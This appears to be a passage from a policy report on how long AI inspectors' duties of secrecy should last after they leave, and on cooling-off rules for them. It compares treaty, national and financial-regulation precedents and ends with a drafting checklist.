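The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) protects similar kinds of secrets but arranges its rules differently. Article VII of its Statute, as quoted in an IAEA document, forbids the director general and staff to disclose any industrial secret or other confidential information they learn through their official duties. The clause doesn't mention former staff, but the IAEA's Staff Regulation 1.06, which closely resembles the OPCW's, covers them. Staff may not pass on non-public information, use it to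 private advantage or publish anything based on it without approval, and these obligations "shall not cease upon separation from the Secretariat".

Under safeguards rules, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also promises secrecy to the states that admit inspectors. The rules reprinted in IAEA (2026) require the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. An inspector may share such a secret only with the director general and with colleagues whom the director general has authorised because their safeguards work requires it. The agency's comprehensive safeguards agreement with Iran has its own confidentiality provision in Article 5.

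These promises influence how much companies are willing to show. When a US nuclear company asks for special treatment of information intended for the IAEA, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) weighs the company's competitive position against the US promise to cooperate with the IAEA. The NRC's rule requires it to consider the IAEA's duty to protect commercial secrets. If former IAEA inspectors were known to reveal such secrets, the company would have a better argument for withholding the information. An AI developer could make the same argument to its own government.

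Staff across the UN system have similar duties. UNGM, the UN's procurement portal, reminds them that the ban on disclosing confidential information or using it for private advantage continues after they leave. ITU (2017), a notice to staff of the UN's telecommunications agency, adds that neither former staff nor serving staff looking for work elsewhere should take improper advantage of their positions. This would cover an inspector who hinted at a rival's secrets in a job interview, as Apple alleges its employees did with OpenAI.

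| Rule | What a leaver may not do | Duration after leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, confidentiality annex | Disclose confidential information to unauthorised persons | No end date |
| OPCW secrecy agreement | Break the terms of the standard text | Five years |
| OPCW Staff Regulation 1.6 | Disclose non-public information, use it to private advantage, or publish from it without approval | No end date |
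| IAEA Statute, Article VII | Disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information | Former staff not mentioned |
| IAEA Staff Regulation 1.06 | Much the same as OPCW Regulation 1.6 | No end date |
| UN standards of conduct | Divulge confidential information without authorisation, or use non-public information to private advantage | No end date |

The OPCW's permanent ban on disclosure is in its treaty, while the IAEA's is in its staff regulations. An organisation can usually change its staff regulations more easily than governments can amend a treaty, so the OPCW's ban is more durable, but any mistakes in it are harder to correct. Nobody has yet tried such a rule for AI, so it might be wise to put the basic ban in the treaty and leave definitions and time limits to regulations.

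### Should the duty ever end?

The main argument for a fixed term is that commercial secrets lose their value over time. If a training method loses half its value every 12 months, about 3% is left after five years. With a half-life of 4 months, practically nothing is left. Once the information is worthless, a former inspector's silence benefits neither her nor the developer.

A fixed term is also fairer to the leaver in one respect. Ten years into a new career, she may not know whether she learned a technique from company A's files, from a published paper or from her own work. The longer the duty lasts, the harder it is to separate her general expertise from A's secrets, and a strict employer might keep her off useful projects to be safe. A known end date gives her and her employer certainty.

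The main argument for a permanent duty is that some knowledge doesn't become outdated. A chemist who knows how to make a nerve agent from ordinary ingredients shouldn't be free to explain it after five years, and an AI inspector shouldn't be free to publish a way past a biological-weapons filter that still works. A permanent duty of silence is also a small burden for most people because, unlike a non-compete, it lets them take the job they want as long as they don't talk about certain things.

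Inspected parties also have to decide how much to show before they know which inspectors will leave. A state or company with a secret that will matter for ten years has good reason to hide it from inspectors who will be free to talk after five. A permanent duty of secrecy can therefore make inspections more thorough, even if most of the secrets it protects stop mattering much sooner.

The OPCW and IAEA rules are too broad, because they cover everything non-public that staff learn through their position, however trivial. They also require the head of the organisation to approve any publication based on this information, and the requirement never expires. If a former AI inspector became convinced that the inspectorate had ignored evidence of a dangerous model, she would have to ask its head, whom she was accusing, for permission to warn the public. A five-year limit would let her speak eventually,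 though by then it might be too late to do any good.

A treaty could solve this without weakening the duty of secrecy. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans disclosure to "unauthorized persons", which leaves room to authorise someone in advance. An AI treaty could name a panel to which serving and former inspectors may always report a danger, including the confidential details. The panel would have to be independent of both the inspectorate and the developer, and its members would need to sign secrecy agreements.

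For everything else, how long the duty of secrecy lasts should depend on the information. The OPCW already lets a state set an expiry date when it hands over information, but without one the information stays confidential indefinitely. An AI inspectorate could instead make commercial information expire by default. Test results might stop being confidential a year after the model's release, and training methods after five years, unless the developer gives a reason for a longer period. Dangerous knowledge would stay secret indefinitely, and the inspectorate's test questions would stay secret for as long as it used them. Departing inspectors would get a list of the categories of information they had seen, with the expiry date of each.

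Developers would probably ask to extend secrecy for nearly everything, so someone at the inspectorate would have to refuse the weak requests. A permanent duty covering everything would avoid that work. But an inspector is more likely to comply if she gets a short list of what still matters than if she has promised never to mention anything she saw.

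## The duty of secrecy after leaving a national regulator

The treaty that established the OPCW expressly covers former staff. Some national secrecy laws don't, and under those an inspector's duty may end the day she leaves. The inspector who joined company B would remember the same things about A and C whether she had worked for the American, European or British oversight body, but different laws would apply to her.

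### Who counts as an "officer or employee"

The main American law is section 1905 of title 18, known as the Trade Secrets Act. Federal staff who disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year. NASA's *Disclosure of Confidential Information* quotes the section as covering what they learn through "any examination or investigation". The protected subjects include trade secrets, processes and a firm's "style of work", according to a more recent copy at PolicyRisk. The training method that A abandoned would almost certainly be protected.

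It is much less certain that the section applies to someone who has left. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of confidential information generally* (2021) covers a person who discloses the information "being an officer or employee of the United States", which most naturally means that she must hold the post when she discloses it. The same sentence also covers private companies' employees assigned to a federal agency under one exchange programme, but there it says "is or was assigned". Congress evidently knew how to cover people who had left, and did so only for this group. The section therefore still binds a company engineer after her assignment ends, but apparently not a career official who has resigned.

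The penalty supports this reading, because it includes removal from office, which can't happen to someone who has already left. A prosecutor could reply that "being an officer" describes how the person learned the secret, even if she revealed it after leaving. An archived U.S. Department of Justice manual, *Protection Of Government Property*, requires proof that the defendant "was an officer or employee", which fits both readings because every trial concerns past events. American courts are supposed to resolve real doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, but they get few chances to consider this one. TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a page from a group that tracks federal enforcement, lists two prosecutions under the section in fiscal year 2026.

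Anyone designing safeguards should therefore assume that section 1905 doesn't cover former staff. It does apply until the last day of employment, so the inspector commits the offence if she describes A's method in a job interview at B before she resigns. Putting her on paid leave instead of releasing her at once would keep the criminal duty in force for longer.

The section also covers only disclosure, though this includes making information known "in any manner". Quietly steering her own research away from the method would not count as disclosure, though telling a colleague "I wouldn't bother" might.

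### Laws that cover former staff

Congress has written better secrecy clauses for other regulators. Chemical companies must give the Environmental Protection Agency formulas and manufacturing details that competitors would like to see, and drug companies must give similar information to the Food and Drug Administration.

| Law | Whom it covers | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 | Serving federal staff; current and former secondees under one exchange programme | Disclosure |
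| Pesticide act, section 10 | Serving and former federal staff; contractors and their employees | Wilful disclosure by someone who knows it is prohibited |
| Toxic-substances act, section 14 | Any individual who obtained protected information under the section | Wilful disclosure by someone who knows it is prohibited |
| Food and drug act, section 301(j) | Any person | Revealing a protected method, or using it to one's own advantage |

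The pesticide act names any "former officer or employee". The toxic-substances act of 1976 did too, until Congress rewrote the clause in 2016 to cover any individual who obtained the information, whatever their job. The newer wording is safer because nobody can escape it by arguing that they were a secondee or consultant rather than an employee.

Both acts make the offence harder to prove than section 1905 does, because the prosecutor must show that the former employee knew the disclosure was prohibited and made it wilfully. A careless remark is therefore not a crime, which seems fair to people who may have to keep quiet for decades. The pesticide act also leaves civil remedies intact, so a company can still sue over such a remark.

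The food and drug act is the only one of the four that forbids using the information as well as disclosing it. But it forbids use only to the person's "own advantage", a weakness it shares with the OPCW's staff regulation. It also protects only methods and processes that qualify as trade secrets. If Congress copied it for AI, the law would not cover a model's test scores or the government's own test questions.

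### Leaving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

None of the three better laws would apply to someone leaving the Center, because each covers only information that the government obtains under that act. The Center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as Cybersecurity Dive notes, and the institute is part of the Department of Commerce. The Center's employees are federal employees, so section 1905 applies to them while they work there but probably not after they leave.

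Other rules fill some of the gap. Anyone with access to classified information signs a lifelong nondisclosure agreement with the government, but a developer's training method isn't classified just because a government tester has seen it. Federal civil law lets a company sue a person who discloses or uses a trade secret acquired under a duty to keep it secret. If A learned of the disclosure or use, it could sue under this law, but a way past its biological-weapons filter may not count as a trade secret.

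The Center could close most of the gap without waiting for Congress by having each tester sign an agreement that covers both disclosure and use of confidential information after leaving. Federal law requires such agreements to include a statement preserving the signer's right to report wrongdoing. A breach would lead to a civil claim instead of a prosecution, which is a weaker deterrent but much better than a duty that ends with the job.

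Secondees need the same agreement as career staff. Academics often join federal agencies on temporary assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which treats them as employees under section 1905. When they return to their universities, where a developer may be paying for their research, they are in the same position as career staff who leave.

### The European Union

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids EU officials, other staff and committee members from disclosing professional secrets, particularly information about companies, "even after their duties have ceased". The AI Office is part of the European Commission, so the rule applies to its inspectors.

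An EU court held in *Bank Austria Creditanstalt* (2006) that information is a professional secret only if a limited number of people know it, its disclosure is liable to cause serious harm, and the interest at stake deserves protection. The duty can therefore fade as the information loses its value, even if no one has set an expiry date. In *Evonik Degussa* (2017), the EU's highest court held that business information at least five years old is normally out of date, unless its owner shows that it still matters. That case concerned the publication of a cartel decision rather than a former official, but it suggests how a court might treat A's abandoned method in year six.

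The EU's Staff Regulations add two more specific duties. Article 17 bars officials from disclosing without permission anything they learned in the line of duty that isn't already public. Article 19 bars them from revealing such information in legal proceedings without permission. Both duties continue after they leave and apply to temporary and contract staff as well as permanent officials. If A sued B in a national court and called the former inspector as a witness, she would need the Commission's permission before answering. The Commission could refuse only if the EU's interests required it and the refusal wouldn't expose her to criminal consequences. She wouldn't need permission to give evidence before the EU's own courts.

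These rules ban disclosure but do not mention use. If the inspector uses A's secrets to guide B's research without revealing them, A would have to rely on national trade-secret laws, which an EU directive has harmonised and which cover unlawful use.

Article 78 of the AI Act, the confidentiality clause, is broader. It applies to the Commission, national authorities and "any other natural or legal person" involved in applying the Act. This includes outside experts whom the AI Office appoints to evaluate a model, and who may get access to source code. They must keep what they obtain confidential to protect trade secrets, the effectiveness of inspections and public security, among other interests. An inspector's test plans and a weakness in A's filter fit this list more easily than they fit a law about trade secrets.

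Article 78 doesn't mention people who have left, and it applies "in accordance with Union or national law". For a former Commission official, the relevant law is Article 339 and the Staff Regulations. For someone who has left a national authority in one of the 27 member states, it is that state's law, which may be stricter or looser. A developer that shows the same documents to inspectors from several countries could get different protection from each.

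The duty is least certain for the AI Act's scientific panel, which advises the AI Office and can warn it that a general-purpose model poses a risk. Under the rules the Commission adopted in 2025, the panel has up to 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. Article 68 of the Act requires them to be independent of AI providers, to declare their interests publicly and to keep what they learn confidential. It doesn't mention the time after their term, and the Staff Regulations don't apply to them automatically because they aren't officials. Article 339 covers "members of committees", and a court might well decide that this includes the panel. It would be simpler to have each expert sign an undertaking that expressly continues after the term ends. Most of the experts keep their other jobs, so they could use a provider's secrets in those jobs from their first day on the panel.

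### The United Kingdom

A tester at the AI Security Institute is a civil servant, since the institute is part of a government department. The Civil Service Code forbids civil servants from disclosing official information without authority, even after they leave. The code is part of their terms of employment, so the government could sue a former tester who broke it.

A developer could also sue a former tester under the law of confidence, which judges developed without a statute. In *Coco v A N Clark* (1969), the court required that the information be confidential, that the circumstances create a duty to keep it confidential, and that someone use it without authorisation. The law of confidence therefore covers a tester who uses Company A's information to steer Company B's work without disclosing it, which section 1905 does not. Company A gave the institute its information for a safety test,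 and a tester who knows that has no right to use it for Company B.

English courts do more to protect a former employee's freedom to use general skill. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), a sales manager left a poultry business and set up a rival, using what he knew of its customers, routes and prices. The Court of Appeal found for him because an employee's implied duty after leaving covers only trade secrets and information of similar sensitivity. The inspector may therefore use her general sense of which experiments tend to fail, but this freedom does not extend to her knowledge that A spent months on a particular method and gave it up. A written agreement should give examples of both kinds of knowledge so that a judge does not have to draw the distinction years later.

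The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes only some leaks by former civil servants a crime, though many people assume it covers them all. It applies to anyone who "is or has been" a Crown servant or government contractor, so it doesn't have the American gap. But it protects only certain subjects, mainly security and intelligence, defence, international relations and the prevention of crime. A's training method is none of these. A way past a biological-weapons filter could fall under the prevention of crime if its disclosure were likely to lead to an offence. Information that the institute received from an intelligence agency would fall under security and intelligence.

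The National Security Act 2023 carries much heavier penalties, but only for leaks connected with a foreign power. Under section 2, a person can be jailed for up to 14 years for obtaining or disclosing a trade secret without authority if she acts for a foreign power or intends to benefit one, and knows or should know that she has no authority. The section applies to everybody, including an inspector who has left the institute. She could face this charge if she took A's method to a foreign ministry, but taking it to B, an ordinary company, would probably not be a crime under either act.

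### A criminal duty in financial regulation

British banks have stronger protection than British AI developers when they share secrets with a regulator. When the Financial Conduct Authority or the Bank of England's supervisors receive confidential information about a business in their work, section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 forbids disclosing it. The ban covers anyone who "is or has been" employed by the regulator, along with auditors and experts whom the regulator instructs. Under section 352, a breach can lead to two years in prison.

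The ban's most useful feature for AI is that it also applies to anyone who obtains the secret "directly or indirectly" from the regulator's staff. If the inspector had supervised banks and told a colleague at bank B what bank A was planning, the colleague would commit an offence by passing it on. The colleague would have a defence if she had taken reasonable care and neither knew nor had reason to suspect that the information was confidential.

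The section bans disclosing information but not misusing it. Misuse is a separate offence that applies only to people who received the information through an official channel and broke the conditions attached. The regulator can release information with the consent of both the business that supplied it and the business it concerns, or under regulations that list permitted recipients. The ban doesn't cover information that is already lawfully public or summaries that don't identify any particular firm.

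A duty of secrecy backed by criminal penalties might persuade developers to show inspectors more. It might also put off researchers who could work elsewhere without risking prison, and it could deter former inspectors from warning the public about a dangerous model. Punishing only wilful breaches, as the pesticide act does, would put off fewer recruits, and a list of people to whom former inspectors may always speak would make it easier for them to raise concerns. With both safeguards, making deliberate disclosure a crime seems reasonable for a regulator that can demand access. The AI Security Institute depends on invitations and on recruiting people whom developers would pay far more, so it has more to lose from threatening its staff.

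### China's rule for assessors

China's interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. Article 19 requires the institutions and people who take part in safety assessments and inspections to keep state secrets, commercial secrets and personal information confidential, and forbids them to leak this information or unlawfully give it to others.

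The rule names individuals as well as institutions, which helps when an outside laboratory does the testing. It covers what they learn in performing their duties but has no provision for what happens after those duties end. China's law on state secrets, revised in 2024, requires people who held sensitive posts to keep such secrets after they leave. A developer's training method will usually be a commercial secret, not a state secret, so its protection after an assessor leaves depends on other Chinese laws and any agreement the assessor has signed.

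### What the American laws and bills of 2026 require

American legislators considered this question in 2026 and mostly left it to contracts. An earlier version of California's AB 1405, a law on AI auditors, did include a duty of secrecy. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) preserves that text, which let an auditor disclose a client's confidential information only with written consent or under one of several exceptions. One exception allowed disclosure to another registered auditor for professional consultation, even if that auditor also worked for the client's rival. The duty had no end date, but an "auditor" could be a whole corporation, so it wasn't clear that the duty applied to an employee who left the firm.

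The legislature removed the duty of secrecy before the bill became law on 9 September 2026. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars individuals from discussing jobs with a company while they are auditing it, but doesn't mention that company's competitors. Accountants have their own client-confidentiality rules, so an accounting firm's staff may owe a duty that an AI specialist doing the same audit does not. The state agency in charge can still adopt further standards of integrity and professional conduct before registration becomes compulsory in 2029, and these could restore a duty of secrecy and extend it to former employees.

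SB 813, which the governor signed the same day, creates a state designation for organisations that assess AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains no duty of secrecy for their current or former staff. The agency must consider conflicts of interest, lapses in cybersecurity and doubts about an organisation's integrity when it drafts rules for withdrawing the designation. The risk of losing the designation gives an organisation a reason to prevent leaks, but it does not deter people who have already left.

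Illinois goes furthest in requiring audits. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315, lets the developer impose confidentiality obligations on the auditor and restrict note-taking, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains. An auditor's staff will therefore owe whatever duty after leaving the developer writes into the contract, provided the contract covers individuals. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that each audit report must list the people who worked on it, which would help a developer check that they had all signed confidentiality terms.

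A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, follows the same approach. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent it to committee on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for annual compliance auditors at large developers and for licensed verifiers with a continuing role at the very largest. A developer may impose confidentiality on the compliance auditor to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, but its confidentiality terms for a licensed verifier must be "narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information". A verifier could argue that this wording doesn't cover a way to bypass a biological-weapons filter, even though the verifier would probably see more of the developer's safeguards than the auditor would.

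The bill handles subcontractors well, since they take on every duty of the verifier that hires them, including confidentiality. It also limits access to the developers' confidential reports to government staff who need to know what is in them. But it doesn't add a duty for those staff when they leave the government, so the gap in section 1905 would remain. The bill also exempts verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests, but that doesn't stop a former official from talking about them.

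Another clause would make licensed verifiers immune from claims for losses that result from a catastrophic risk of a model they assessed, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. If a verifier's former employee leaked a way past a filter and attackers used it to cause a billion dollars of property damage, the verifier might claim immunity even if its own carelessness had made the leak possible. It is unclear whether the former employee could claim it too. Congress could prevent this unintended effect by excluding breaches of confidentiality from the immunity.

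A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would make government testing of frontier AI compulsory. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. As introduced, it would let the department demand source code, training data and model weights, which is far more than most testers see today. Private contractors run nearly all of the department's national laboratories. If those laboratories did the testing, most of the testers would not be federal employees, and section 1905 might not apply to them even during the work. The bill would need a contractor clause like the one in the pesticide act.

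None of the four American audit laws and bills requires former staff to protect the auditor's own test questions, and developers' contracts are unlikely to protect them either.

### A drafter's checklist

The wording in this table is a starting point for a statute, and the precedents show where similar language already exists.

| Clause | Suggested wording | Reason or precedent |
|---|---|---|
| People | "Any person who is or has been" an employee, secondee, contractor or adviser | The UK financial law uses "is or has been"; section 1905 shows the cost of leaving it out |
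| Information | Anything learned through the work, "whether or not recorded", including remembered knowledge | The OPCW's definition covers what an inspector has perceived or retained |
| Subjects | Trade secrets, test results, weaknesses in safeguards, and the oversight body's own test plans | A law limited to trade secrets may miss the last two |
| Conduct | "Disclose or use, except for the body's work" | "To private advantage" lets a government official or a nonprofit's employee escape |
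| Recipients | Anyone who receives the information and knows, or should know, that it is confidential | The UK financial law follows information beyond the regulator's staff |
| Duration | "Continues after the person's duties end", with an expiry date for each category of information | Article 339 covers the first part; weaknesses should stay secret until the developer repairs them |
| Public information | An exception for information that is lawfully public | A hacker's leak shouldn't free the inspector to confirm or explain it |
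| General skill | An exception for skill and experience, with examples | Without examples, a court has to draw the line that it drew in *Faccenda* |
| Safe reporting | Named bodies to which a serving or former inspector may always report danger or wrongdoing | AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees who report their firm |
| Testimony | A court may hear the evidence in private; the body must answer a request for permission within a fixed time | Article 19 requires permission, which could otherwise delay a trial |
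| Consent | The developer may release its own information but not the body's test plans | Each secret needs its own owner's consent |
| Fault | A crime only if the disclosure or use is knowing and wilful; a civil claim for carelessness | The pesticide act combines a wilful offence with civil remedies |
| Who may sue | Both the oversight body and the developer whose secret it was | Under the OPCW's secrecy agreement, an injured company has no contract with the leaver |
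| Acts abroad | The duty applies wherever the person lives or works | A British tester may well take a job in California |

The clauses on fault and recipients need legislation, because an oversight body can't create a crime by contract and a contract binds only the people who sign it. The American and British institutes could put nearly everything else into a personal agreement now. They should ask staff to sign it before giving them access to a developer's material, because someone who has already accepted a job at B has little reason to sign one.

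## Waiting periods and bans on the next job

A personal agreement can forbid the inspector to use what she knows about company A, but if she steers B away from the method A abandoned, A will probably never find out. Even if it did, it would have to prove that she remembered the failure and relied on it, and that B wouldn't have dropped the idea anyway. It is much easier to find out whether she works at B, which is the main argument for barring the job as well as the disclosure. But a ban also stops people who would have kept every secret.

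Legislators wrote most existing bans to prevent favouritism. They feared that an inspector who hoped for a job at a company would go easy on it, or that her old colleagues would do her favours once she worked there. A rule designed for that problem can miss departing staff who put a company's secrets at risk.

### Bank examiners in the United States

Since December 2005, a senior examiner who leaves a US banking regulator has had to wait a year before working for a bank she examined or any company that controls it. According to the Federal Register's *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005), the ban applies if she was the bank's senior examiner for at least two of her last 12 months in the job. If she breaks the rule, the regulator must seek a fine of up to $250,000, an order barring her from the industry for up to five years, or both. The eCFR, an official online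 copy of federal regulations, shows in *One-year post-employment restriction* that one regulator's version was still in force in June 2026.

Few examiners count as senior. An examiner qualifies only if she has continuing, broad and lead responsibility for a bank that takes up a substantial part of her time. The regulators left out people who examine one subject, such as a bank's computer systems, and people who divide their time among many banks, because they thought such examiners were unlikely to form the close relationship with a single bank that worried Congress.

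Under a similar rule for AI, the inspector who tested A, B and C could probably join B at once, because none of the three took enough of her time. If she had led the inspection of A alone, she would have to wait a year to join A, which already has the confidential information she learned there, but she could join B the next day. An inspector who covers one topic at all three developers would be exempt as a specialist, even though she is the best placed to compare them.

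### The EU's banking directive

The EU's revised rules for bank supervisors come closer to protecting secrets. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (2024) requires member states to bar supervisors, for at least six months, from joining a bank they directly supervised. Members of the supervisory authority's governing body must wait at least 12 months. The rules have applied since 11 January 2026 and also cover the rest of the bank's corporate group, as well as firms that provide services to the group, unless the leaver takes no part in that work.

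The directive also covers a supervisor who examined bank A and wants to join its competitor, bank B. Member states may let their authorities impose a wait in such cases, of at least three months for staff and six for members of the governing body. These minimums are half those for joining a bank the person supervised. To protect secrets, the longer wait should apply to joining the competitor, because A's secrets would probably keep most of their value after three months.

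This gap would matter less at an inspectorate that examined every leading AI developer, because most of its staff would have inspected any large developer they might join. It would matter more for inspectors who had worked on only one developer, and for moves to start-ups that nobody had inspected yet.

The wait starts when the supervisor stops supervising the bank, even if she resigns later. In the meantime, the authority must keep confidential information about that bank from her. Someone who stops work on a bank on 1 March and leaves the authority on 1 July, after four months of other work there, can join the bank on 1 September.

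The European Banking Authority (EBA)'s *Guidelines on supervisory independence of competent authorities under Directive 2013/36/EU* (2026) let a supervisor serve the waiting period in a job without access to sensitive information, on secondment to another public body, or after leaving. Where national law allows a longer wait, the supervisory authority should consider how much confidential information she saw, how senior she was and what the new job involves. The guidelines also cover secondees, and authorities may extend them to contractors.

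An authority may shorten the six-month wait to three months if a longer wait would unduly restrict its ability to hire people with the necessary skills, particularly where the national labour market is small. This exception would cause trouble in AI, where so few people can test frontier models that an AI inspectorate could claim it almost every time.

### Permission for each job

EU institutions and the British government require departing staff to report each new job or seek approval for it. Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations, which applies to the AI Office, requires former officials to tell their institution about any job, paid or unpaid, that they intend to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution may forbid it or attach conditions. The institution must decide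 within 30 working days, and if it doesn't reply by then, it is taken to have consented.

Article 16 can cover any employer, including a rival developer, a start-up or a foreign government. But an inspector could join a competitor of a company they had inspected simply because a busy personnel department missed the deadline for a decision. An AI oversight body that copied the article should require a written decision whenever a departing employee has inspected a competitor of the new employer.

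The UK Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* require officials below the most senior grades to apply for permission to take a job if they have had access to commercially sensitive information about the prospective employer's competitors. The rules normally apply to these officials for one year after they leave, and to senior civil servants for two. The department can impose a waiting period of up to two years from the last day of paid service, or bar the leaver from particular areas of the new employer's business. Under such a condition, B might be able to hire the inspector if she did no work on training methods for a year.

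The Cabinet Office warns in its guidance that conditions or a delay can't always deal with exposure to commercially sensitive information. When they can't, the department will advise the applicant that the job is not appropriate.

The same guidance treats a return to a former profession as a mitigating factor, which makes the move easier. That is reasonable if the concern is that someone used a government post to get a job in industry, but it makes little sense if the concern is leaked secrets. An inspector who returns to B, where she used to work, knows as much about A as any other inspector and has a better idea of which of A's secrets B could use.

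The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which houses the AI Security Institute, has let at least one senior official move without a wait. Its *Business appointment rules advice, January 2023 to September 2024* records that the director of its Digital Economy Unit left on 14 April 2024 and joined IBM the next day. The department told him not to use privileged information and barred him from lobbying the government for a year. DSIT's *Business appointment rules advice 2026* records that its Head of AI Incubation left on 31 March and started at the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, on 13 April. Neither job title suggests that the person inspected AI models. The rules require departments to publish decisions only about senior grades, so outsiders may never learn how DSIT treats an ordinary tester.

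Until October 2025, the most senior officials and former ministers had to consult ACOBA, the committee that advised on Rishi Sunak's job at Anthropic. According to *ACOBA's closure*, a government notice, the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards now handles ministers and the Civil Service Commission handles senior officials. Stuart (2025), who heads the Commission, points out in *Advising on exits* that the rules still belong to the government. The Commission gives advice, but the prime minister normally makes the final decision on the most senior officials.

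In *The end of Acoba*, Markson (2025) reports that the committee's final chair, Isabel Doverty, warned that restructuring was not enough without stronger rules. The Commission can publish breaches, but the Institute for Government notes that the government can't require former ministers to repay money without new legislation. After Matt Clifford moved to Anthropic, openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's sovereign AI* called for a statutory cooling-off period. None of this changes much for a junior tester, because her own department decides her case.

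### Patent examiners

American patent examiners see inventions before the public does. Section 4 of title 35 of the US Code bars them from applying for a patent, or acquiring an interest in one except by inheritance, while they are employed and for one year after they leave, but it doesn't restrict where they work afterwards. Patents they apply for later can't have a priority date, which decides whose invention came first, earlier than one year after they left. A former examiner who spends the year developing an idea therefore gains no head start over someone who files during that time.

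An AI oversight body could adopt a similar rule for inspectors who start companies, but it would do little to protect training methods, which developers often keep secret instead of patenting.

The existing rules differ most in whether they protect a company whose rival hires the inspector:

| Rule | What triggers it | Length | Does it cover a rival she never inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US senior bank examiners | Serving as a bank's senior examiner for 2 of the last 12 months | 1 year after leaving | No |
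| EU banking directive | Direct involvement in supervising a bank | At least 6 months after that work ends; 12 for the governing body | Only if the member state allows it; at least 3 months, or 6 for the governing body |
| EU Staff Regulations, Article 16 | A job related to the last 3 years' work that could conflict with the institution's interests | Duty to report jobs for 2 years | Yes |
| UK Business Appointment Rules | Several triggers, including access to competitors' sensitive information | Rules apply for 1 or 2 years; waits of up to 2 years | Yes |
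| US patent examiners | Any job at the patent office | 1 year after leaving | No; it restricts patents, not jobs |

The British trigger is the best model for an AI oversight body, and the directive's starting date would improve it. The body could bar an inspector from joining any competitor of a developer whose secrets she had seen. The waiting period would start on the day her access to those secrets ended.

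### Former intelligence staff and foreign governments

In the 2010s DarkMatter, a cybersecurity company in the United Arab Emirates, hired former employees of American intelligence agencies. Reuters reported in 2019 that some of them had worked in a unit that hacked the devices of activists, journalists and foreign officials for the Emirati government. In September 2021 three former managers, all of whom had worked in US intelligence or the military, agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve federal criminal charges. Taking the job was not itself a crime, but they were charged with hacking and with supplying military services without an export licence.

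In 2022 Congress amended 50 U.S.C. 3073a to ban some former intelligence staff from working for foreign governments. The ban applies to people who leave posts that intelligence agencies have designated for their access to especially sensitive information. It lasts 30 months for most countries and is permanent for a short list that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also covers work for companies that a foreign government controls or largely finances. The director of national intelligence can grant waivers. Former staff must report work for foreign governments, and a knowing and wilful violation can lead to five years in prison.

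The ban applies to very few AI inspectors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation isn't an intelligence agency, so its staff could go to work for a foreign ministry without breaking this law. The ban could cover a tester at the National Security Agency if the agency had designated her post.

The ban is much longer than the waits for commercial jobs. After 30 months, a training method with a 12-month half-life would keep about 18% of its value. A permanent ban makes sense for security weaknesses that developers may never fix. The list of countries also makes the law simple to apply, but an international inspectorate could hardly use the same list because some of the countries on it might be members.

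### Inspectors who return to their own government

If a treaty barred former inspectors from all government work, a career official who joined an international inspectorate would have no job to go back to, and governments would have little reason to nominate their experts.

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM depended heavily on experts lent by governments, which usually kept paying them. The United States also supplied surveillance flights and intelligence.

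In January 1999 *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. American officials acknowledged the eavesdropping but said it was meant to help UNSCOM find hidden weapons. In March the *Post* reported that American intelligence had also hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system without telling the organisation's leaders. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, denied that it had spied for any country.

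Iraq had for years accused UNSCOM of spying and had stopped cooperating before these reports appeared, so the reports did not end the inspections. The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never returned. A year later the Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC, a commission whose staff were UN employees on UN pay. Hans Blix, who led it, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that the inspectors would give none in return.

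A waiting period would not have prevented the problem at UNSCOM, because the dispute was about what happened during inspections. Seconded inspectors were in effect still working for their governments. An AI inspectorate should therefore employ and pay its inspectors itself, at least those who see developers' secrets, even if this slows recruitment.

For inspectors who go home, the treaty could list government posts that member states promise not to give them for a year or two, rather than ban government work altogether. Posts in intelligence, military cyber operations, trade negotiations on AI and any state programme to build AI models would be obvious candidates. The inspectorate couldn't fine a government that broke the promise, but it could refuse to hire more of that country's officials.

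Such a promise is harder to check than a ban on commercial jobs. A government could give the inspector an ordinary post in its transport ministry and send an intelligence officer to question her for an afternoon. A ban on certain posts would keep her from using her knowledge in her daily work. That is useful against a trade ministry but probably does little against an intelligence service. The inspectorate would protect developers better by limiting what she saw in the first place. For example, it could keep her away from a developer's security arrangements if her government had a strong interest in breaching them.

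### What a paid wait costs

Leavers need support while they wait. The EU banking directive entitles supervisors to appropriate compensation, which should be proportionate to the length of the wait, according to the recitals in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Under the less generous Cabinet Office rules, a British department should first try to find the leaver other work, and only then consider whether to pay her.

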